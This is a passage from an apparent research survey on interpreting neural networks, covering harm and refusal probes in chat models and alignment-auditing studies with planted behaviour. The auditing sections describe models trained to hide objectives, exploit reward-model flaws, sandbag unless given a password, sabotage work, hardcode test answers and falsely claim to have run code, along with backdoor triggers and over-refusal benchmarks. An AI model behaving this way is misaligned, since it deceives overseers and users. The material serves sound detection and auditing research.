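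Language models can now do some of the inspection. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) cut out the sounds that best explained a classifier's decisions, had several models describe them in words, and used another model to find recurring themes. They tested the method on sets of recordings with and without misleading correlations. The method doesn't require anyone to name a shortcut beforehand, but a person must still review the themes and decide whether any indicates a shortcut. It may be harder to apply to scans, because a cue people can't see is harder to describe than a sound. For chest X-rays, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses a model to judge whether features found by a sparse autoencoder respond to a collapsed lung or to the drain that doctors insert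 to treat it.

Newer and larger models still use shortcuts. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) found that when a model was asked to tell normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones, one of its most important concepts was "wiring", from pacemakers and heart monitors. Like the asthma rule, this shortcut reflects the care that patients received. *RoentMod* (2025) edits real X-rays with an image generator, and its results indicate that leading models that diagnose several diseases may use one finding as a shortcut for another.

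DeGrave and colleagues could show that a marker affected a network's answer, but not which internal parts processed it. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) looks for those parts and examines whether removing them would help or only make the network less accurate. This matters because, according to the paper, clinics routinely receive networks trained elsewhere, with different scanners and labels, without another check of what the networks rely on.

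## Chat models: internal features of harmful requests

A chat model is a language model that its developers have trained further to answer users' requests and refuse some of them. The developers want it to follow the rule "if a request is harmful, the output is a refusal", but it may have learned "if a request contains alarming words, the output is a refusal". The two rules give the same result for most requests, but only the second leads to a refusal of "How can I kill a Python process?", which a programmer might ask about a frozen program. This question comes from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts with the same alarming words in both groups. Tsatsos (2026) used XSTest in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* to study how models represent harm.

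Conditions on single words are therefore about as unhelpful as conditions on single pixels, so researchers look for features in the model's activations instead. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a new list of numbers for every token. In Llama-3.1-8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. In the formulas below, x is one such list, usually taken at or near the end of the request.

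### Three ways to extract a feature

The simplest method, as in the newer concept activation vectors, is to take the difference between two averages:

d = m₁ − m₂

where m₁ is the average x for a set of harmful requests and m₂ the average for a set of harmless ones. The score of a new request is d · x, which is high if x lies far in the direction that leads from the harmless average to the harmful one.

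Suppose each activation has only two numbers. In the table, the harmful requests average (5, 2) and the harmless ones (2, 1), so d = (3, 1). The point halfway between the averages scores 12, a natural threshold.

| Request | x | Difference of means (threshold 12) | Linear probe (threshold 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (4, 1) | 13 | 1 |
| Harmful | (6, 3) | 21 | 1 |
| Harmless | (1, 0) | 3 | −1 |
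| Harmless | (3, 2) | 11 | −1 |
| New, unlabelled | (5, 4) | 19 | −1 |

A linear probe learns its direction by fitting the labels. A common kind is logistic regression, which estimates the probability that a request is harmful as

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

and training adjusts the weights w and the constant b. The last column shows the scores w · x + b for w = (1, −1) and b = −2. This probe gives the harmful requests a probability of 73% and the harmless ones 27%. It takes advantage of the fact that the two numbers rise and fall together within each group, which the difference of means ignores.

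Both methods classify the four labelled requests correctly, yet they disagree about the fifth. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how similar they are:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. For (3, 1) and (1, −1) it is 0.45, so two directions that separate the same examples perfectly can still be quite different.

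A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labels. It learns a large set of directions dⱼ and rewrites each activation as a combination of a few of them:

x ≈ c + Σⱼ fⱼ(x) dⱼ, with fⱼ(x) = ReLU(eⱼ · x + bⱼ)

Here c is a constant and fⱼ(x) is the strength of feature j, which is zero for most features. One version of the training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ(x)

where x̂ is the reconstruction and the second term penalises the use of many features at once. If the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), for instance, the activation (3, 4) equals 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), for a penalty of 7λ, but it also equals 5 × (0.6, 0.8), for a penalty of 5λ. Training favours the second, which uses one feature. A person or another language model then reads the texts on which a feature is strongest and gives it a name, such as "question marks".

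### Separate signals for harmfulness and refusal

A direction that separates refused requests from answered ones might represent harm, refusal or both, because most refused requests are harmful. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished the two by studying harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the markers that the chat format adds after the request.

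At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model answered lay closer to other harmful requests, but at the end of the prompt they lay closer to harmless requests that it answered. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite pattern. The end of the request therefore mainly carries information about harm, and the end of the prompt about whether the model will refuse.

The exceptions are also counterexamples to the rule "if the harm signal is present, the model refuses", because a harmful request can produce the signal in a chat model without leading to a refusal. In the two-step proofs about ACAS Xu, by contrast, the pattern always led to the required output.

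Zhao and colleagues report a cosine of only about 0.1 between the two directions in Llama 2, but that number is hard to interpret without a baseline. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, calculates that two unrelated directions in OLMo-3, another chat model, would have an average cosine of about 0.012 if activations varied equally in all directions. But at the last token before the answer, activations effectively vary in only about 15 dimensions, so unrelated directions can reach a cosine of 0.41 by chance.

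Changing the activations is a better test. Zhao and colleagues followed harmless requests with the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". They take the second result to mean that the model still treated the request as harmless.

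The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects how the model assesses a request. The second is ambiguous, because "No" is also a typical word of refusal. In an example from the researchers' slides, adding the refusal direction produced "No" even for a harmful request, where the right answer was "Certainly". The direction may simply make "No" more likely. The researchers agreed, when a reader of their online summary asked about this, that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by eliciting words of refusal.

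*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) also found that the two signals differ. In the multilingual model it studied, the harm signal was strongest in layer 9, where activations carry relatively little information about the language of the request. The change that accompanies a refusal was nearly at right angles to the harm signal in every layer and grew much larger in the late layers. Even at its strongest, the harm signal was weak. The averages for harmful and harmless requests differed by 0.95 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.75 if both groups follow normal distributions. The gap was larger in English than in any of the Indian languages, so a threshold set on English requests might miss more harmful requests in those languages.

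The two signals may also arise at different stages of training. Reblitz-Richardson compared OLMo-3 before and after its training as a chat model. Directions that distinguish moral from neutral text existed before this training and rotated by only about 40 degrees during it. The refusal direction was mostly new, with a cosine similarity of 0.155 to its closest equivalent in the earlier model.

Reblitz-Richardson tested what refusal depends on by copying parts of the activations between 42 pairs of matched requests and measuring how the tendency to refuse changed. Copying a single harm direction had about as much effect on refusal as copying all the moral directions, whereas copying more directions kept changing the model's moral judgements. This suggests that refusal in OLMo-3 responds to harm specifically rather than to morality in general. But about three quarters of what influenced refusal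 lay outside the moral directions, so most of what determines refusal remains unidentified. Refusal in Llama, unlike in OLMo-3, seemed to draw on broader moral content.

Chat models also refuse requests for reasons unrelated to harm. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a difference-of-means direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that lack necessary information or ask for something the model can't do. In Google's Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Refusals on safety grounds resembled one another more than they resembled the rest. In a sparse autoencoder, some features were likewise active in many kinds of refusal and others in only a few. Each mean used only 32 requests, so noise probably accounts for some of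 the differences between kinds of refusal.

A feature that predicts refusal may therefore combine several rules, only some of which concern safety.

### Sparse autoencoders and plain probes

If sparse autoencoders find the concepts a model uses, one feature, or a small group of features, should identify harmful requests. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They expected a probe restricted to a few meaningful features to work better on new kinds of data than an ordinary probe, which can use any quirk of the activations.

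They trained on 4,046 examples, with harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, they disguised some of the harmful requests and turned others into harmless tasks, such as counting the words in a harmful text. The 3,850 examples in the final test came from other collections and used disguises and harmless tasks that had not appeared in training.

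The ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and above 0.999 on new kinds of data. The best single feature of the autoencoder could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features fit it but did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the new data. Training the autoencoder further on chats closed only about half the gap for single features.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, asked the same question about 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. For each task, they used validation data to choose the best of five standard methods, then repeated the selection with probes based on sparse autoencoders added to the options. They chose one of the new probes for 14 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The new probes brought no overall benefit when examples were scarce or one class was rare.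 In direct comparisons with an ordinary probe, they also did worse on average when some labels were wrong, and often generalised worse to changed data.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that such experiments don't test whether the features are right. Even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not produce probes that work better on new data, because a classifier that uses few concepts doesn't necessarily generalise better than one that uses many. A DeepMind researcher replied that detecting harmful intent is an important task, and that a large performance gap suggests the autoencoder failed to find the relevant concept.

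Marks is right about probes limited to a few features, but his objection does not explain why probes without that limit also did worse. Smith and colleagues trained probes on the autoencoder's full reconstruction x̂, and these scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new data than probes on x. The reconstruction had evidently lost some information about harm.

A better case for sparse autoencoders is that they can reveal things nobody thought to look for. *Position* (2025) argues that the negative results all come from tasks where the researcher already knows the concept, and that autoencoders are most useful for discovering unknown ones. In the DeepMind study, for example, one of the features that best separated the training groups responded to question marks, because only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed such formatting differences before the comparison, so the autoencoder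 probably helped the ordinary probe that beat it. But Kantamneni and colleagues could find similar flaws by simpler means, so this use doesn't necessarily require an autoencoder.

The distinction matters for rule extraction because a probe trained on people's labels is fitted to the concept those people had in mind, and the model may use a slightly different one. Another participant in the exchange with Marks called this hypothetical concept "schmarmful". A feature for it would be worse than a probe at detecting harm as people define it, but better at predicting what the model does. Testing this would mean comparing features by how well they predict refusals, including mistaken ones.

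### Harm or alarming words?

DeepMind's probes had near-perfect scores, but *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports less reliable results from probes trained on seven chat models. These probes were more than 98% accurate on familiar data but often missed nearly all the harmful requests in other datasets. One probe on Gemma 3 27B was 99.4% accurate on familiar data and detected none of the requests in HarmBench.

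Part of the contrast comes from the choice of measure. HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so accuracy on it depends entirely on where the threshold lies. If all its requests scored just below the threshold but above every harmless request, accuracy would be 0% and the AUC would be 1.

The threshold is only part of the explanation. Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful content of requests but kept the phrasing, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of the altered requests as harmless. Accuracy rose to between 83% and 100% when the altered requests were also rephrased, so these probes had learned to recognise the phrasing of harmful requests. A simple classifier based on word counts did almost as well as the probes on familiar data, which also suggests that the task didn't require understanding harm. DeepMind's training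 data contained harmless tasks built around harmful text, which may have led its probe to rely on something better than phrasing.

Tsatsos compared the probes with a text-only classifier on XSTest, where alarming words can't reveal whether a prompt is harmful. The study trained the probes on four base models, which have not yet had chat training, and then applied them to OR-Bench, a second collection that contains both toxic prompts and prompts that only sound harmful.

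| Model | AUC, XSTest | AUC, OR-Bench | Harmless but alarming prompts flagged | Toxic prompts caught at XSTest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% | 34% |
| Text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | | |

The probes clearly beat the text-only classifier on XSTest, so they detect more than vocabulary. On OR-Bench, their advantage shrank to as little as 0.03. At their default threshold, the probes flagged about a third of the harmless prompts that sound alarming, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions.

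The last column uses a different threshold, set to catch 90% of unsafe prompts on XSTest. On OR-Bench, it caught only 19% to 34% of toxic prompts. A probe can thus keep some of its ability to rank requests on a new dataset even when a threshold set on another dataset misses most toxic prompts.

The probes were more robust to a change of model. Tsatsos applied them unchanged to the chat models built from the same base models. The difference of means had rotated by 17 to 34 degrees, but the AUC on XSTest changed by no more than 0.027.

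Companies already use probes to monitor chats, because a probe reuses numbers the model has already computed. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report that their work informed the probes Google runs on Gemini to detect misuse. They found that existing probe designs worked poorly on inputs much longer than those in training, and developed new ones for longer inputs. They also recommend combining probes with a language model prompted as a classifier.

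*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes probes that check a model's output as the model writes it. The probes average their scores over consecutive tokens so that one misleading token can't trigger an alarm. Averaging could also lower the score of a short harmful passage.

### From features to rules over tokens

A probe gives a score, but a rule has to state a condition on the text. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) extracted such conditions from GPT-2 small, an early language model without chat training. They trained sparse autoencoders on the output of each attention head, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens, and looked for rules that predict when each autoencoder feature is active.

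One feature follows the rule "if the current token is 'then' and 'If' appeared earlier, the feature is active". Two positive scores computed from the model's weights support this. The attention score measures how strongly "then" attends to "If", and the value score measures how much attending to "If" raises the feature's activation. With 24,576 input features, there are about 600 million possible pairs, so the program keeps the 100 earlier-token features with the highest value scores and the 100 best partners for each. It then ranks these 10,000 pairs by their weights or by their influence on a small set of examples.

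The rules for some features also need an exception. One feature becomes active at "com" if "://" appeared earlier, so it looks like a feature for web addresses. But if "twitter" also appears, that word draws attention away from "://" and suppresses the feature. Someone who looked only at texts that activate the feature would see many web addresses and might never notice that Twitter's are missing. Such exceptions are common, although the paper gives their frequency as over a fourth of features in one place and over a third in another. A few features depend on a count, such as how often "games" has appeared.

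Friedman and colleagues conclude that about 100 rules describe most of the features well. The rules worked better in the early layers than in the later ones. But the test compared the texts that activated a feature most with random texts that didn't activate it. Random texts rarely resemble the activating ones, so a rule that wrongly covered Twitter addresses could still have scored perfectly.

The number of rules is also a problem. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and each autoencoder had 2,048 features. At 100 rules per feature, a full description would contain up to 29 million rules and still leave out the layers between the attention heads. The conditions refer directly to tokens only in the first layer. Conditions in later layers refer to features from earlier layers, so rewriting them in terms of tokens makes the rules longer, as with DeepRED.

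No one has used this method to derive a chat model's rule for refusing requests. The results show that parts of a small language model follow readable rules, but they don't yet show how to combine those rules into a statement about the model's answers.

### Principles recovered from choices

A pedagogical method would look for principles in the model's choices instead. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) starts from pairs of responses and a record of which one somebody preferred. It looks for a short list of principles, called a constitution, that allows a language model to reproduce the preferences:

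1. A language model suggests principles that could explain the choices.
2. The program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group.
3. A language model tests each principle on the data.
4. The program keeps the principles that perform best.

Success is measured by agreement, the percentage of pairs for which a language model following the constitution makes the original choice. If a chat model had made the original choices, agreement would measure the constitution's fidelity to that model. The method could be applied to refusals by recording which of two requests a model refuses.

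*Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) points out that a principle based on a single pair, as in the first step, may be too specific. It proposes an improved version and includes a test on artificial data with a known principle, much like the XOR task.

Agreement can also overstate what the principles explain. The language model that applies them already favors some choices, so it might make many of the same ones without a constitution. A fair test would measure agreement with and without the principles. Principles written in words also depend on interpretation, as fuzzy rules do. A constitution with the principle "avoid harmful advice" might reproduce the choices when one model applies it but not when another model or a person does.

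### Why a feature is not yet a bound

A safety bound based on a feature would guarantee that the model refuses whenever the harm score is above a threshold τ. None of the methods in this section provides such a τ. A high AUC does not establish one, and the XSTest threshold failed on OR-Bench. Passing many tests would not establish one either, because users can phrase requests in ways that no test set contains.

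A feature can also predict refusal without causing it. Suppose the model in the two-number example refuses whenever the first number is above 3.5. It refuses both harmful requests and answers both harmless ones, so the difference of means correctly predicts its behaviour on all four. But a request with the activation (3.4, 3) scores 13.2, which is above the threshold of 12, but the model answers it. A request with the activation (3.6, 0) scores only 10.8, and the model refuses it.

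Zhao et al. and Reblitz-Richardson changed activations directly, which can show that a direction affects the output. This method does not show that a particular score always leads to refusal, and the altered activations may not correspond to any text a user could write.

A proof would have to cover every text that produces a high score. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible requests of just 20 tokens, and a chat model is vastly larger than the networks that took hours to verify.

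The bound needs a precise definition of refusal. In most of their experiments, Zhao and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained a standard phrase such as "Sorry". A response could apologise, give the harmful information anyway, and still count as a refusal.

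## Networks with planted behaviour: a test of what extraction finds

When a method finds nothing alarming in a chat model, either it missed something or there was nothing to find. Researchers can tell these apart by training a network to follow a hidden rule, then asking other people or a program to recover it, much as with the hospital tags planted in X-rays. They call such a network a model organism.

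The organisers therefore know the right answer, but a planted behaviour may be easier or harder to find than one that arises in ordinary training.

### Triggers in image classifiers

Someone who can alter part of a classifier's training data can plant a trigger. In *AntidoteRT*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) studied a traffic sign classifier with the planted rule "if there is a white square in the bottom right corner, the output is 'watch for children'". The network gave this output on 97% of images with the square. It also classified 96% of ordinary signs correctly, so a test on ordinary images would not have revealed the rule.

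The method runs the network on correctly labelled images, some of which contain the attacker's trigger, so most of the network's mistakes come from the trigger. A modified version of Prophecy then extracts separate rules for right and wrong answers from the activations just before the output. The wrong answer whose rule has the most support is probably the attacker's target, and the method uses the rules for that answer to flag new images that may contain the trigger.

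| Images | Triggers caught, learning from 25% of the available poisoned images | Triggers caught, learning from 1% | False alarms on clean images (25% version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 86.5% | 54.2% | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 83.1% | 75.8% | 1.7% |
| Traffic signs | 95.4% | 91.8% | 0.5% |

For the digits, 25% meant 1,250 poisoned images and 1% meant 50. Two older methods that need no poisoned examples, STRIP and NeuralCleanse, caught none of the poisoned traffic signs, though STRIP did somewhat better on the photographs (89.1%). Even a low rate of false alarms matters if triggers are rare. If one sign in 1,000 had the white square, there would be about five false alarms for every poisoned sign.

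The rules concern activations, so they don't show what the trigger looks like. To locate it, Usman and colleagues averaged heatmaps over the images that met a rule, subtracted the average for correctly classified images, and blacked out the pixels that stood out. The network then classified 93.5% of the poisoned signs correctly, which is good evidence that they had found the square. The repair mostly failed on a trigger that gave the whole image a sunset colouring, because there was no patch to black out, but the alarm still flagged 88% of those images.

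The method's main limitation is that it needs poisoned examples to learn from. Somebody must already have collected images on which the trigger caused mistakes, even if nobody knew that a trigger existed. The method therefore generalises from a failure that testers have seen, and could not find a trigger that never appeared in their tests.

### The 2025 auditing game

Sam Marks and colleagues ran the best-known test on a language model in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the networks that score a chat model's answers during training. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a model used in the same kind of test, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with one hidden motivation behind dozens of odd behaviours. For example, it put chocolate in every recipe and asked for tips. To succeed, an auditor had to find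 the motivation, not just the behaviours.

The training used invented documents about flaws in reward models, along with examples of the model exploiting those flaws. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open copy of the model, which was also trained not to disclose its objective.

Four teams investigated the original model without knowing the objective, and three found it. The three successful teams had access to the model's weights and training data. The fourth could only prompt the model and read its answers.

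Teams found the objective with several techniques, including sparse autoencoders, questioning the model and searching the training data. But the result is weaker evidence for reading activations than it seems. According to Anthropic, when interpretability tools had helped an auditor win earlier games, they did so by helping trace the odd behaviour back to the training data. That data included documents about the flaws the model exploited, so an auditor who knew what to search for could more or less read the answer there.

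Anthropic later ran the game without giving the auditor the training data. The auditor succeeded in fewer than 3% of trials, and in 12% to 15% when it had a new tool that describes activations in words, according to company results quoted in Machine Herald (2026).

Finding the behaviours is easier than finding the objective. Shenoy and colleagues asked the open copy 100 general questions about itself. Its answers revealed 2 of its 52 planted behaviours, and 16 when they attached an add-on trained to make models report such behaviours. One of the 16 was a behaviour that the model had not been trained on and had inferred from the objective. The objective itself did not appear in any answer. An auditor who knew only the 16 behaviours could not have predicted the other 36, but knowing the objective would at least have suggested what to look for.

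### Questioning a model or reading its activations

One model and four teams are too few to compare methods. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with 14 planted behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with documents describing it or with example conversations, and used two kinds of training to stop the models from disclosing it.

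The auditor is another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the target, and it gets one additional tool. It then submits ten guesses and succeeds if any is right. The table gives success rates over 16 attempts on each of the 56 models.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The target continues raw text, from prompts that a helper model writes | 58.0% |
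| The target writes the user's next message, from a helper's prompts | 53.2% |
| The target continues an answer that a helper began | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Activations shifted towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that read or alter activations did worse than the best questioning tools. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against disclosure, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on models that had learned from conversations, and with the stronger training against disclosure they lowered the success rate by about 3.5 points. Over all 56 models, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

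Sparse autoencoders brought little benefit overall but helped in individual cases. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when discussing specific legislation. The auditor discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting with the model and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance. Two of the questioning tools did better, with 15 of 16.

The scoring doesn't penalise wrong guesses. An auditor that submits one right guess and nine wrong ones gets full marks, so the success rates don't show how often a tool would lead someone to conclude that a sound model is flawed.

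Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, also found questioning more effective. One of their models gave advice suited to a user of a particular gender while denying that it knew the user's gender. When the researchers began a model's answer with words like "My secret is:" and let it continue, the auditor learned the secret more than 90% of the time in two of three settings. Sparse autoencoders and other ways of reading activations helped less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so the secret may not be present in its activations.

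*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about models poisoned during training. Its method tries to identify the affected task by comparing the model's next-word probabilities before and after that training, and access to activations did not improve it. Two signals based on activations ranked the right task among the top three for all 108 poisoned models, but they relied on comparison with clean models trained on the same task, which an auditor would rarely have.

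Shenoy and colleagues planted known behaviours in about 600 copies of a model, then trained a single add-on, a set of additional weights that makes each copy describe its own behaviour when questioned. With the add-on attached to the AuditBench models, the auditor succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool and 44% for the best tool for reading activations. However, Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their own best tool, so the add-on's advantage over plain questioning may be very small. The add-on also works only on models derived from the same original model.

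### When a good signal does not help the auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool can produce accurate evidence and still not help the auditor, sometimes because the auditor doesn't use the tool. In two thirds of the attempts where the auditor could ask the target to continue raw text, it never did. The same method performed best in the benchmark when a helper wrote the prompts.

Tools could also distract the auditor. It found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts by chatting alone, but in only 37 of 64 with Petri's transcripts, because it relied on them and asked the target fewer questions. Shifting activations towards honesty made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the auditor pursued these false leads.

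In other cases, the auditor had the evidence but didn't draw the right conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which are closely related to this behaviour. But the auditor then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating.

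Evidence can also get lost in a summary. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two sound ones. An automated agent tested all five, and a researcher who read its results classified every model correctly within two hours. The agent's reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur. In its notes on individual conversations, the agent had almost always flagged the sabotage, but it left this out of its overall report, and many milder faults obscured the sabotage in the averages. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the worst scores.

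A tool should therefore be judged by how much it improves the auditor's conclusions. A high AUC for a probe or a plausible name for a feature isn't enough to show that improvement.

### Decoys and false alarms

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) took false alarms into account. One team prepared five models, two of which were built to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not underperform deliberately but had odd habits meant to mislead the auditors, such as using too many double negatives. A second team had 160 hours of work to identify the two underperforming models.

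The team classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two guilty models and accusing all three sound ones. It would have done better by calling every model sound. Reading transcripts contributed most to these mistakes. Probes for deception correctly flagged one of the guilty models on many tests, but the double negatives also triggered them, and the team didn't know how far to trust the probes.

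In a second round, the team could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer from a test was enough to restore the full hidden ability on that test. But it sometimes also improved models that had no hidden ability, so the team still got only two of the five right. Such training is therefore more useful for restoring hidden abilities than for detecting them, because a developer can apply it to every model without knowing which ones have them.

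The add-on of Shenoy and colleagues later gave a weak signal on the two models that hide abilities. These models described themselves as hiding abilities in 33% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that don't hide any. A single such answer is therefore poor evidence, though a difference in rates over many answers is better.

### Does success on planted behaviour carry over?

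The main objection to these tests is that planting a behaviour may leave unusually clear traces. Minder, Dumas and colleagues make this case in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They ran 33 model organisms on 10,000 ordinary texts that had nothing to do with the planted behaviour. For each of the first few tokens j, they computed the average difference

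δⱼ = average of (activation after planting − activation before planting)

in a middle layer. When they added this difference to the activations of a model trained on false facts about baking, the model wrote about cakes even when asked for a joke. An auditor with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject of the training, and over 30 times better at identifying details, as one that could only chat.

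They suspect that the models had overfitted to training data on a single subject, and found that mixing in unrelated text mostly removed the traces. Cywiński and colleagues had the same problem in an earlier draft, where they trained two of their three kinds of model without unrelated chats. The methods that read activations worked unrealistically well on one of the two.

However, mixing in other text isn't a dependable remedy. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, by seven methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often, which earlier comparisons had not done. They then used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Adding unrelated data clearly lowered the oracle's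 accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

The planting method mattered more. On average, the oracle recognised the habit 41.1% of the time in models trained on it directly, but only 16.3% in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers. The rate was 10.8% when the researchers added the habit to the model's normal chat training, which is closer to how an unplanned behaviour would arise. Sparse autoencoders gave so little usable signal that the paper leaves them out of its main results. The models were very small and the habits harmless, but the experiment makes it hard to rely on a success rate measured with only one planting method.

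Planted behaviour could also be harder to find than natural behaviour. Taylor and colleagues point out that their models were trained directly to hide their abilities, as a dishonest developer might train them. If a model instead developed this strategy on its own, the strategy might be visible in its written reasoning. The models in AuditBench were also trained not to disclose their behaviour, which would not normally be true of a model with an accidental fault. The tests may therefore be too easy for tools that read activations and too hard for questioning, in which case the gap between the two would be larger on natural behaviour.

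Direct evidence from natural behaviour is scarce. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reported that an agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours and also brought out unplanned behaviours in Claude 4, such as the "spiritual bliss" state.

The best evidence that a method can work on both comes from Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. Their idea is that a model relearns a behaviour it already has more easily than it learns a new one. They train it on blatant examples of the behaviour while allowing only a share p of the trainable weights to change, and compute

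R = e(p) / e(1)

where e(p) is a score for how strongly the model then shows the behaviour, and e(1) is the score when all those weights can change. A high R at a small p suggests that the behaviour was already there.

The method distinguished five planted models from matching sound ones, which ten kinds of questioning had failed to do. It also separated seven AuditBench models from the model they were built on. Kane and colleagues then tried it on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes falsely claims to have run code. Nobody planted this behaviour, and another team had found it only through a large search for prompts. With 5% of the weights, R was 0.64 for these false claims and 0.00 for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that the search had not found.

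This result is encouraging, but the researchers already knew what they were looking for. Someone has to name the behaviour and write a few hundred examples of it before the method can test for it, so the method could not have discovered the false claims by itself. The right value of p also varies. For displays of distress by Google's Gemma 3 27B, the paper reports that 5% was enough in one experiment and 15% to 25% in another. Kane and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

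A fair test on natural behaviour would need auditors who don't know what to expect and a complete list of the behaviours to find. Organisers have that list when the behaviour is planted, but nobody has one for an ordinary chat model, so researchers can count the behaviours a tool finds in it but not the ones it misses.
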